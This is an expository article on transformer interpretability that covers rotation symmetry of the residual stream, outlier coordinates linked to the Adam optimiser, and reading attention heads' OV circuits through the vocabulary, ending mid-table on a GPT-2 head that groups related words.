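The output version of the prototype claim is about what a head writes to the residual stream, which stretching the head's keys or values does not affect. The stream's symmetry is rotation, which changes every coordinate but not the model's outputs, so in theory no single coordinate should mean anything. But some coordinates of trained models behave very differently from the rest, and recent papers disagree about how much single coordinates mean.

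### Rotating the residual stream

An orthogonal matrix $\Omega$, with $\Omega^\top \Omega = I$, rotates vectors and may also reflect them, without changing their lengths. Applying any such matrix to a whole model takes three changes.

1. Every embedding $x$ becomes $\Omega x$.
2. Every matrix that reads from the stream gains a factor $\Omega^\top$ on its right. In a head, $W_K$ becomes $W_K \Omega^\top$, and $W_Q$ and $W_V$ change in the same way. So do the input matrices of the feed-forward layers and the unembedding, the final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.
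3. Every matrix that writes to the stream gains a factor $\Omega$ on its left, so $W_O$ becomes $\Omega W_O$.

A head in the first layer now computes the key

$$(W_K \Omega^\top)(\Omega x) = W_K x ,$$

which is the old key. Queries, values and attention weights also stay the same, so the head writes $\Omega h$ where it used to write $h$, and the stream becomes $\Omega x + \Omega h = \Omega(x + h)$. The next layer therefore receives the old stream in rotated form, and the argument repeats up to the unembedding, where $\Omega$ cancels for the last time. The nonlinear step inside a feed-forward layer causes no trouble. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rotation cancels before that step and returns after it.

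So far, any invertible matrix would work as well as a rotation if its inverse replaced $\Omega^\top$. Normalisation rules out the others. Many recent models use RMS normalisation, which divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size before each layer. A rotation keeps that size the same, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. A stretch changes the size by a factor that depends on the vector. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that the division commutes with every orthogonal matrix, and notes that it does not commute with invertible matrices in general. RMS normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which depends on the axes, but one can move the gains into the next matrix before rotating.

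Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In two dimensions, layer normalisation turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which layer normalisation also turns into (−1, 1), but a quarter turn of the original result gives (−1, −1). In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) removed this obstacle to rotation symmetry. Because subtracting the mean is a linear operation, they could move it into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream. This leaves an equivalent model with RMS normalisation, for which they proved the symmetry.

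*SliceGPT* uses rotation symmetry to shrink models. It rotates the residual stream so that its axes line up with the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the axes with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, OPT 66B and Phi-2, which kept 99%, 99% and 90% of their performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a random rotation to make it easier to store a model's numbers in 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits is normally inaccurate because a few very large coordinates require a coarse scale for all the others. In the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B, these outliers disappeared after the rotation. Llama-2 70B in 4 bits kept 99% of its task performance, and the small loss came from the rounding, since the rotation alone doesn't change the output.

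Rotation preserves every length and angle within one model, so it also preserves every cluster and the variance ratio $R$, but it changes the individual coordinates. In the six invented outputs for animals and furniture, the first coordinate separates the classes (4 against −4) and the second carries no information about them. After a quarter turn, only the second coordinate separates them. After an eighth of a turn, cat is at (2.1, 3.5) and table at (−3.5, −2.1), and the sign of either coordinate distinguishes all three animals from all three pieces of furniture. A coordinate that separates two classes therefore does not prove that the model prefers that axis.

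### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

Tim Dettmers found that large transformers have a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. If a model's axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread over many coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause of these large values. The paper's 200-million-parameter model had a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of these exceeded an absolute value of 6 at some point in a test batch.

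To avoid an arbitrary threshold, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are by dividing the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean by the squared variance. They computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector, then averaged over many tokens. If features point in random directions, each contributes roughly Gaussian coordinates, and their sum is Gaussian too, with a kurtosis of 3. If instead 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a single outlier has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A value well above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features' own activations could happen to be Gaussian.

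The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the model's own axes. The researchers then tested possible causes.

- Layer normalisation depends on the axes, so they trained a model with RMS normalisation and a single gain for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its tails were if anything heavier.
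- Computers round numbers, and rounding could favour some axes over others. They rotated the trained weights of the RMS model at random. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by far less than it does between two random seeds.
- Rounding might still matter during training. They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all the layers, and another with a different rotation at every read and write. Both reached the same loss as the baseline, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream.

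The model with one shared rotation still had heavy tails in the coordinates that its layers used for computing. In exact arithmetic, it is an ordinary model with its residual stream written in different coordinates, so heavy tails were expected unless rounding in the stream caused the outliers. In the model with independent rotations, the layers had no common axes, and only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. Outliers seem to arise only when many layers share the same axes.

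Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimiser, Adam, because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, but they did not claim to have proved it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes all weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the root of a running average of the squared gradient. It does this separately for each weight, so the update depends on the axes. For example, Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. With a gradient of (1, 0) it moves one weight, but with the same gradient turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), it moves both, and the step is 1.4 times as long.

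A later experiment compared Adam with SGD plus momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Both optimisers average past gradients, and such an average rotates with the gradients, so the contrast suggests that Adam's division is responsible. *S2D* (2026) cites this contrast among several lines of evidence that the extreme sizes are by-products of optimisation that the model does not need. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides further evidence with OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, which nearly eliminated the outliers.

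Adam does benefit from the usual axes, however. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) proved that SGD follows the same path in rotated coordinates, then trained models with Adam in a randomly rotated space of all their weights. GPT-2 trained 16% slower, and a vision transformer 96% slower. This is consistent with the equal losses that Elhage and colleagues found, because a global rotation mixes weights from different layers, while theirs mixed only the coordinates of the residual stream. When Maes and colleagues rotated only the weights leading into each neuron, GPT-2 trained slightly better than it did without rotation. Adam's benefit from particular axes in weight space is therefore poor evidence that the residual stream's coordinates have meanings.

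### Aligning separately trained models

If training with Adam gave each feature its own axis, two models trained from different random seeds should mostly differ in which axis holds which feature. Matching them would require reordering the axes and flipping some signs, with little mixing between axes.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m, an open language model with a 512-dimensional stream, and several seeds of a tiny model trained to track nested brackets. For each pair, he ran a single batch of text through both models and found the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of activations onto the other, which is called a Procrustes fit. He then applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed to the others. Its reconstructions recovered 85% to 99% of the variance with the fit, but without it they were worse than a constant guess from the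 third layer's output onwards.

McCann describes the fitted rotations as uniformly random and gives three measurements for Pythia:

| Measurement | Result | Would a mere reordering of the axes give a similar result? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the identity matrix | 31.99; random rotations give about 32.00 | Yes |
| Distribution of eigenvalues | Indistinguishable from random rotations | Yes, roughly |
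| Distance from the nearest reordering | 29.6; McCann attributes the drop from 32.0 to the search itself | No |

The last column follows from the mathematics and is not in McCann's paper. A random reordering of 512 axes typically leaves only about one in place, so it is as far from the identity as a random rotation, and its eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The eigenvalue test, to which McCann gives most weight, therefore cannot detect preferred axes, but the distance from the nearest reordering can. If the true map reordered the axes and flipped half of them, that distance would be at most about 22.6. The measured distance of 29.6 is good evidence that most axes do not match one to one between seeds. It is weak evidence about a handful of outlier axes, which would barely change the total. The fit is also poorly determined in directions where the activations hardly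 vary, so some of the apparent randomness may be noise.

One rotation makes the models match less closely than the reconstruction figures suggest. In the bracket model, reconstruction after rotation reached 98% to 99% of the variance, but random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations reached 94% to 98%. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct data with the right mean and covariance without detecting any of its features. McCann also checked whether each of the autoencoder's features fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation accounts for much of the difference between seeds, but many individual features still do not match.

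Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their directions without rotating them. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the two models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among some 4,000 directions should reach only about 0.2. McCann explains this by proposing that the directions used for writing align while those used for reading do not, but a rotation of the stream would turn both. The autoencoders could match without any agreement between the models if they started from the same random weights and moved little from them.

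### Categories in single coordinates

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, by contrast, claims that a model's standard coordinates already form a usable set of features, in which a coordinate's sign represents content and its size represents confidence. Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through four language models, one token at a time, and recorded the signs at one layer. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or colours, he chose 50 example tokens and looked for coordinates whose sign separates them from the rest of the vocabulary.

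Nalagatla scored this separation by AUC, the chance that a random member of the category ranks above a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The best single coordinate averaged between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the model. An AUC of 0.80 could mean that the coordinate is positive for 90% of animals and for 30% of all tokens. In Qwen 3.5-4B, which has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, that 30% would be about 74,000 tokens, so the coordinate alone would be a very poor animal detector. The paper's AUCs of 0.975 to 0.993 come from what he calls a prototype, a pattern of expected signs over many coordinates. He ranks tokens by the share of those signs that they match.

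His controls show that the categories are real. In untrained models, the average score for the best coordinate fell to between 0.60 and 0.68, and random sets of 50 tokens also scored lower than every real category. But neither control tests whether the axes are special, because neither rotates the trained model's own activations. A rotated copy would still contain an animal cluster. The vector from the average token to the average animal would have coordinates of many sizes in any basis, and the largest of 2,560 random coordinates is typically about 3.6 times their standard deviation. The search would therefore find some coordinates that separate animals fairly well, whichever axes it used. Rotating the activations at random and repeating the search would test this, and would take little compute because the activations are already on disk. If the scores dropped sharply, the standard axes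 would be privileged for these categories.

Nalagatla offers two further arguments for the axes, but neither distinguishes them from other linear directions. First, logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate, raised the AUC by only 0.018, and for coordinates with an AUC above 0.7, its weights had the expected sign 99.9% of the time. He concludes that the classifier aligned itself with the axes. But in any basis, a classifier will usually give a positive weight to a coordinate that is higher for animals, and a direction with weight on hundreds of coordinates is not close to any one axis. Second, a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. This shows that a linear direction is enough, but it cannot show that rotation is unnecessary, because logistic regression can already learn any linear direction.

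The results of the interventions also fit a direction spread over hundreds of axes. While a model generated text, Nalagatla forced the coordinates in a category's pattern to the opposite of their expected signs, keeping their sizes. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and category, the scores of the category's words fell by between 5 and 24 points. Flipping an equal number of random coordinates did much less, though it lowered the scores by up to 4.3 points. Forcing the pattern's coordinates to their expected signs also did little, which he takes as proof that sign matters and size does not. But as he acknowledges, most of the large coordinates already had the expected sign. This control therefore barely moved the vector, while the main intervention moved it a long way. The effect appeared only after he had flipped some 200 to 500 coordinates, and flipping a single coordinate had no effect.

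The findings of McCann and Nalagatla can both hold if "single coordinates carry categories" means only that some coordinates in each model correlate with a category. A random rotation between seeds would then change which coordinates correlate with it. If the phrase instead means that every seed gives the same features their own axes, it conflicts with McCann's finding that the rotation between seeds is far from any reordering of the coordinates. Seeds could still have preferred axes that hold different mixtures of features. Neither paper's results rule this out, and the two papers studied different models. Even within one model, Nalagatla found that the coordinates for a category overlap between distant layers no more than chance would predict, so a label for coordinate 47 would apply to only one layer.

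### Preferred axes and a head's prototype

Whether a head merges "cat" with "dog" depends on distances, so preferred axes don't affect the answer. Outliers can still mislead a researcher who measures merging by cosine similarity. If two unrelated vectors each have 1,280 random coordinates of unit variance, setting the same 60 coordinates to 6 in both raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.64. Rotating the stream hides the outliers but leaves this cosine unchanged. Only subtracting the average vector over many kinds of token removes the effect.

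Even if a head's vector for animals lay along a preferred axis, that would show only that training had treated the axis differently from a random direction, possibly just because of Adam's division. The axis could still stand for "living thing", or respond to animals along with something unrelated. A direction can also affect the model's output without being a preferred axis. Guda, in a post on LessWrong, measures the stream relative to the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts. With that direction set aside, scrambling the directions of greatest variance changed the generated text after about one token on average, compared with 23 for a random subspace of similar size. Directions defined through the model's weights in this way turn with the stream, so a rotation does not affect the result.

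A sign pattern for animals does not imply merging either. The patterns that Nalagatla found without labels in Qwen 3.5-4B cover about 900 of its 2,560 coordinates on average. Two animals can match in sign on all 900 and still differ in the sizes of those coordinates and in the other 1,660. He also detected all 175 categories in the models' keys and values, but a head that kept every animal distinct could pass that test. The head-space symmetry also makes the coordinates of a value vector arbitrary.

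To compare a head's animal vector between two models trained from different seeds, we need either a fitted rotation or a reference that both models share, such as their vocabulary. Failing to find the vector in the second model after fitting a rotation would not prove that it is missing, because at least half of the features in McCann's test had correlations below 0.5 even after the fit.

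## Reading a head's output through the vocabulary

The coordinates of a head's output have no fixed meaning, but every language model has a fixed list of input and output tokens, and no rotation can change which embedding belongs to "cat". Researchers can therefore avoid the rotation problem by describing a head in terms of the tokens it reads and the tokens it makes more likely. This also makes the prototype claim concrete, since we might expect a head that turns animals into "animal" to raise the score of the word "animal" whenever it attends to "cat" or "otter".

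### The token-by-token table

Let the columns of $W_E$ be the token embeddings, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding, with one row per token. Elhage and colleagues proposed multiplying both with the OV circuit:

$$T = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E .$$

The entry $T_{s,t}$ is how much the head directly raises the score of token $s$ when it attends only to token $t$. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries.

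Rotating the residual stream by $\Omega$ turns the three matrices into $\Omega W_E$, $\Omega W_{OV} \Omega^\top$ and $W_U \Omega^\top$. The new table is

$$(W_U \Omega^\top)(\Omega W_{OV}\Omega^\top)(\Omega W_E) = W_U W_{OV} W_E = T ,$$

so every rotation cancels. The head-space symmetry cancels too, because it never changes $W_{OV}$.

$T$ can still change in one small way without affecting the model's output. Adding the same vector to every row of $W_U$ adds a different constant to each column of $T$, but it shifts all scores equally, so the final softmax gives the same probabilities. Only differences within a column are meaningful, so a researcher should subtract each column's mean before comparing "cat" with "dog".

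A complete column of scores preserves almost all the information in the vector the head writes. The vocabulary is far larger than the stream's dimension, so two tokens will normally have the same centred column only if the head writes the same vector for both, apart from any part that shifts all scores equally. The full table could therefore show whether a head merges a class of tokens. But people can't read 50,000 scores per token, so they usually look at only the top ten or so.

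### Three words and three heads

This example uses a two-dimensional stream and a three-word vocabulary. Each word's embedding and unembedding are the same vector: (1, 1) for "hot", (−1, 1) for "cold" and (0, 2) for "temperature". The head multiplies the first coordinate by a number $a$ and leaves the second unchanged. Each cell below lists the resulting scores for "hot", "cold" and "temperature", in that order.

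| Head | Attending to "hot" | Attending to "cold" | Attending to "temperature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ($a = 2$) | 3, −1, 2 | −1, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Opposite ($a = -2$) | −1, 3, 2 | 3, −1, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Prototype ($a = 0$) | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |

The copying head gives the highest score to the word it attends to. The opposite head gives the highest score to "cold" when it attends to "hot", and to "hot" when it attends to "cold". The prototype head produces the same scores whichever of the two it attends to, with the highest going to the name of their class. Rotating the stream by a quarter turn would change every vector in the example but leave every number in the table the same.

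When $a$ is 0.9, attending to "hot" gives the scores 1.9, 0.1 and 2, and attending to "cold" gives 0.1, 1.9 and 2. The top word is "temperature" both times, just as for the prototype head. But the head writes (0.9, 1) for "hot" and (−0.9, 1) for "cold", which have a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Someone who recorded only the top word would wrongly conclude that the head merges the two words.

### An antonym head

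Layer 9, head 1 of Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, shows the opposite pattern in a trained network. The evidence comes from a table restricted to 108 words, which form 54 pairs of antonyms such as "true" and "false". For a little over 60% of the words, the highest score belonged to the word's antonym, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Some of the misses are harmless. The head maps "loud" to "soft", for example, while the list expected "quiet". By visual inspection, 11 of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters contain a head of this kind. (The method follows earlier work on successor heads, which map "first" to "second".)

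The eigenvalues of the OV circuit, which no rotation can change, are consistent with the label. The largest are negative and nearly real, so the head reverses some directions of the stream, as the toy head does with $a = -2$. Attempts to isolate and manipulate those directions gave no clear result. Replacing a head's output with its average tests whether the model uses that output. In two of the four models tested this way, the head with the best antonym table also had the largest effect on antonym prediction.

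An antonym head specialises in a class of words but doesn't merge them, since it must keep "hot" and "cold" apart to swap them. Pythia-1b also has a head that fits the prototype claim better. When it attends to "north", it promotes "north", "south", "east" and "west". If "south" produced nearly the same column, this head would merge the compass points, although the shared vector would stand for all four words rather than a typical one. The list of promoted words doesn't show whether the head merges them, because the columns could still differ as much as those of the toy head with $a = 0.9$.

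### From single tables to whole models

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of reading to all of a transformer's weights, including the feed-forward layers and the QK circuit. A matrix that acts on the residual stream can be applied to vocabulary scores if the scores are first translated back into a stream vector. An exact inverse exists for this step, but Dar and colleagues use the transposed embedding matrix because a person can read only the top few tokens, and under the exact inverse those tokens represent the whole vector badly.

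Models with the same tokenizer share a vocabulary, so this method can compare them without a fitted rotation. Dar and colleagues matched two versions of BERT trained from different random seeds, and each layer of one aligned well with the same layer of the other. They also moved a sentiment classifier's learned weights into a different model through the two vocabularies. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified film reviews with 70% accuracy without further training. Guessing would give 50%, so the vocabulary carries some information between models, but the transfer is imprecise.

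Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the table into a score. For a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they collected a set $D_R$ of word pairs $(t, s)$ and computed the share of pairs in which $s$ is among the $k$ highest entries of column $t$:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(t,s)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\, s \in \text{top-}k \text{ of column } t \,\big].$$

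For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. To check that threshold, they replaced the heads with random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

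Of the 20 relations, "object to superclass", which has pairs such as "tiger" and "animal" or "carp" and "fish", is the closest to the prototype claim. Pythia-12B has 19 heads that pass the threshold for this relation, and the best scored 0.74 (34 of 46 pairs). Llama-3.1 70B has 13 such heads and Llama-3.1 8B has none.

The scores predict what heads do on real input. Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by the word, and checked which tokens each head promoted. For the superclass relation in Pythia-12B, these results correlated with the table scores at 0.87. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 at a time. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.39 on superclass questions, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 on control tasks. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered superclass accuracy to 0.68.

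This is good evidence that some heads promote the name of a class when they attend to its members, which supports the label part of the prototype claim. It doesn't establish merging, because a head gets a full score for "tiger" and "otter" if "animal" is in the top ten for both, whatever else it writes. The removal experiment supports the claim about use, but only for a large group of heads together.

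### The concept lens

A table can also combine several heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, including words like "waxwing" that a tokenizer splits into pieces. They used two prompts, one in which the whole word had already appeared and one in which it had not. They took each head's output just before the word's first piece in the first prompt and patched it into the same position in the second. The first piece came next in both prompts, and they measured how much the patch raised the probability of the second piece after it. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word. Replacing the outputs of the best such heads with their averages made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not impair word-for-word copying.

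*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* adds up the OV circuits of the 80 highest-ranked of these heads in Llama-2-7b to form the concept lens $L$. Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ and then by the unembedding gives a list of words, and in Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, this list serves as a view of the hidden state's meaning. The quantitative test is an analogy. Each word gets a fixed opening, such as "She travelled to Athens", and the model supplies a hidden state for its last token. The lens passes if

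$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

is nearer to $L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to the vector of any other word in the task. The reported accuracy is 80% with the lens and 47% with raw hidden states. Summing the OV circuits of every head in the model generally did worse than the lens on tasks about meaning.

This success is evidence against merging, because if the lens sent all capitals to the same vector, Athens and Beijing would tie and the test would fail. The 80 heads together must therefore keep capitals distinct, although an individual head might still merge them. The heads may, however, merge different words for the same thing. Feucht patched these heads from a prompt that translates "boat" from Japanese to Chinese into one that translates from Spanish to Italian, and the model then produced the Italian "barca". Such transfers worked almost 40% of the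 time. A class of words for "boat" in several languages is much narrower than "vehicles".

The lens is also crude. Eighty heads of 128 dimensions each can fill the model's 4,096-dimensional stream, and Feucht concedes that their sum discards no direction completely. Keeping only the sum's 256 strongest directions gave about the same accuracy. The 80 heads also sit in different layers and read different versions of the stream, so the model never computes their sum on a single hidden state.

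### Singular vectors

Another approach does without a list of input words. Millidge and Black (2022), whose work Elhelo and Geva cite as a forerunner, split a weight matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The head measures how far its input points along $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes that amount of $u_i$. The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. Multiplying $u_i$ by the unembedding gives a list of tokens. Rotating the stream turns $u_i$ into $\Omega u_i$ and the unembedding into $W_U \Omega^\top$, so their product is unchanged, as before.

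The lists are often coherent. In GPT-2 medium, one head in layer 22 has separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in the same layer has directions for cold, rain, killing and dogs, which no single label fits well. Random matrices did not produce coherent lists. Removing the second head's "fire" direction lowered the probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt far more than removing its other directions did. Millidge and Black found that roughly 70% to 90% of directions in later feed-forward layers were interpretable, but they made no such systematic count for heads and give only examples.

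A reader objected that singular vectors are not unique when singular values are equal. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, rotating $u_1$ and $u_2$ within their plane, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle in theirs, gives an equally valid decomposition. Suppose $u_1$ promotes words about newspapers and $u_2$ promotes words about Twitter. Then $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are equally valid singular vectors, and their top tokens may suggest different labels. When the singular values are only nearly equal, a little noise in the weights mixes the vectors. The reader pointed to a plot in which nearly all of a head's singular values appeared to be either about 10 or about 0.

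One author replied that the plot was misleading. An OV circuit in this model has only 64 nonzero singular values, and the drop to zero after the 64th made the rest of the curve look flat. In a new plot, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none looked very close to its neighbour.

The reply resolves the problem of exact ties, but the vectors are still sensitive to noise. If 64 values fall evenly from 10 to 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, neighbours differ by about 4.5%. A disturbance that mixes two neighbours and is 1% of their size can then turn both vectors by about 12 degrees. The first few directions may be better separated, but a label for the fortieth should be treated with caution.

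For the prototype claim, there is a way to avoid the problem. The squared distance between a head's outputs for two tokens is

$$\lVert f(t) - f(t')\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \big(v_i^\top (x_t - x_{t'})\big)^2 ,$$

which stays the same however one rotates vectors with equal singular values. It also shows why a list of animal words under one $u_i$ is not evidence of merging. That direction may respond equally to "cat" and "dog" while several others tell them apart.

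A researcher should also examine the smaller singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weights of trained transformers with random matrices and finds clear differences in the smallest singular values as well as the largest, which suggests that training shaped both. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations within one head. However, a 64-dimensional head has at most 64 such directions, all perpendicular, so the decomposition cannot separate features in superposition.

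### Where the vocabulary misleads

The table is computed as if a head read plain embeddings and wrote straight to the final layer, but most heads do neither. To correct the input side, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward layer, except in Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping this step gave better results. Context also changes what a head reads. For the relation between a word and its last letter in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the table and the head's behaviour fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

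The output side is harder to correct. A head in an early layer can write "animal" in a direction that barely affects the unembedding's output, and a later layer can convert it into a direction that does. The early head's table would look almost empty. When Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the most prominent entries of each head's table in GPT-2 xl and Pythia-6.9B, it reported a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The tables can't show whether the early heads do nothing that words can describe or write information that only later layers can use.

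A prototype might not be close to any word's vector. If the toy vocabulary contained only "hot" and "cold", the prototype head would add 1 to both words' scores whichever word it attended to. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so the head would appear to do nothing, even though it maps both words to (0, 1), which later layers can use. Real vocabularies are larger, but many classes have no one-token name, and the average of thirty animal vectors may not point to anything a reader would recognise.

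Short lists add another risk because someone has to choose which entries to read. Elhelo and Geva compared two reasonable ways to choose them for the heads of GPT-2 xl. One takes the largest entries in the whole table. The other picks the tokens whose embeddings the head lengthens most, then takes the top entries in those tokens' columns. The two selections overlapped by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two researchers could describe the same head from almost entirely different evidence. Fixing the word pairs before looking at the table, as the relation scores require, removes much of this freedom but also limits the search to relations that someone has thought of.

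### Words as reference directions

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that words can be used to locate features inside the network. They start from the fact that OV circuits and the unembedding are linear. If a linear map can read a feature from the hidden state $h(c)$ in every context $c$, then some fixed vector $w$ gives the feature's value as $w^\top h(c)$. They conclude that the relevant information lies in a subspace that does not depend on context. From this they derive the "Self-Reference Property", that a token's hidden state is proportional to the direction of the feature the token stands for. On this account, one can find the "France" direction by running the word "France" through the model.

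The second step does not follow from the first. The fixed vector $w$ constrains only a hidden state's component along $w$. If $w$ is (1, 0) and a token's hidden state is (1, 3), the feature's value is 1, but the hidden state points 72 degrees away from $w$. Saurez and colleagues write a hidden state as a multiple of the feature's direction plus a perpendicular remainder, and they give no reason in their proof why the remainder should be zero when the word stands alone. They also describe "Apple" as carrying both a fruit direction and a company direction, and its hidden state cannot be proportional to both.

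The experiments support a weaker claim than proportionality. For each head of LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the output for a class word with the average output for descriptions that avoid the word, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The class word's output was more similar to that of descriptions of its own class than to that of other classes' descriptions in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters. (The paper's text gives a slightly different range, 89.6% to 98.6%.) A head passes this test even if the two similarities are 0.31 and 0.30, whereas proportionality would require a similarity of 1 or −1.

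They also used the class words to classify descriptions, after subtracting the average of all the class words. That subtraction is sensible, but it would be unnecessary if each word held only its own feature. With six animal classes, guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Without any training, the best head in LLaMA3-8B was right 84% of the time, and the best head in GPT-2 small was right 25% of the time. Picking the best head after seeing the results inflates both figures.

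A word such as "mammal" is therefore a usable reference for the label part of the prototype claim. Rotating the residual stream also rotates the word's direction, so comparing the head's output with that direction gives the same result after any rotation. The comparison also doesn't require the head to write in the output vocabulary's coordinates. But a head can pass the classification test while writing clearly different vectors for two mammals, as long as both vectors are closer to "mammal" than to "fish" or "bird".

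## GPT-2 heads that group related words without merging them

A head's attention scores can be used to test whether it merges related words, without a reference direction. If a head gives every animal the same key, then "dog" must attend to an earlier "dog" exactly as strongly as to an earlier "cat". GPT-2 small has one head that groups words by meaning but fails this test, and probably a second.

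### Head L1H5

L1H5 is head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the second layer since numbering starts at zero. In this head, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" to "green" and "blue", and "Monday" to "Tuesday". A word does not attend to itself, even when it occurs several times. If the text contains no other word of its kind, it attends to the marker at the start of the text. An earlier survey of all 144 heads described L1H5 only as showing "succession or pairs related behavior".

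The L1H5 study shuffled words from several categories into prompts such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24" and marked the positions each word should attend to under these rules. Each word's penalty is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the share of its attention that goes to the marked positions. The penalty is 0 for a perfect match and 0.69 when half the attention goes elsewhere. L1H5 had a far lower average penalty than any other head in the model.

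Next, the author replaced the output of each earlier component with its average. Only the token embeddings and the first feed-forward layer mattered. Averaging out the position embeddings or the first attention layer had almost no effect, so L1H5's scores depend on which two words it compares and hardly at all on their positions. One can therefore compute a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary without running any text through the model. The ten tokens that score highest for "red" are all spellings of green, blue, yellow and white. "red", "Red" and "RED" are all missing, so the head excludes the word itself and not just the identical token.

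### How a word can score low with itself

Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors the head receives for two words, and let $G = W_Q^\top W_K$ be the QK circuit, so that the score of $x$ on $y$ is $s(x,y) = x^\top G\, y$. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S = (G + G^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $T = (G - G^\top)/2$. Since $x^\top T x$ is always zero, $T$ does not affect a word's score on itself. In L1H5, $S$ alone reproduces both the grouping and the self-avoidance.

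A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $p_i$ of length 1, so a word's score with itself is

$$s(x,x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (p_i^\top x)^2 .$$

Squares are never negative, so a self-score can fall below zero only through negative eigenvalues.

A hypothetical two-dimensional head shows how this produces grouping without self-attention. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the words are cat (2, 1), dog (2, −1), red (−2, 1) and green (−2, −1). The first coordinate separates animals from colours, and the second separates the words within each class. The score of "cat" on "dog" is $2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot (-1) = 5$.

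| Query | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "red" | Score for "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
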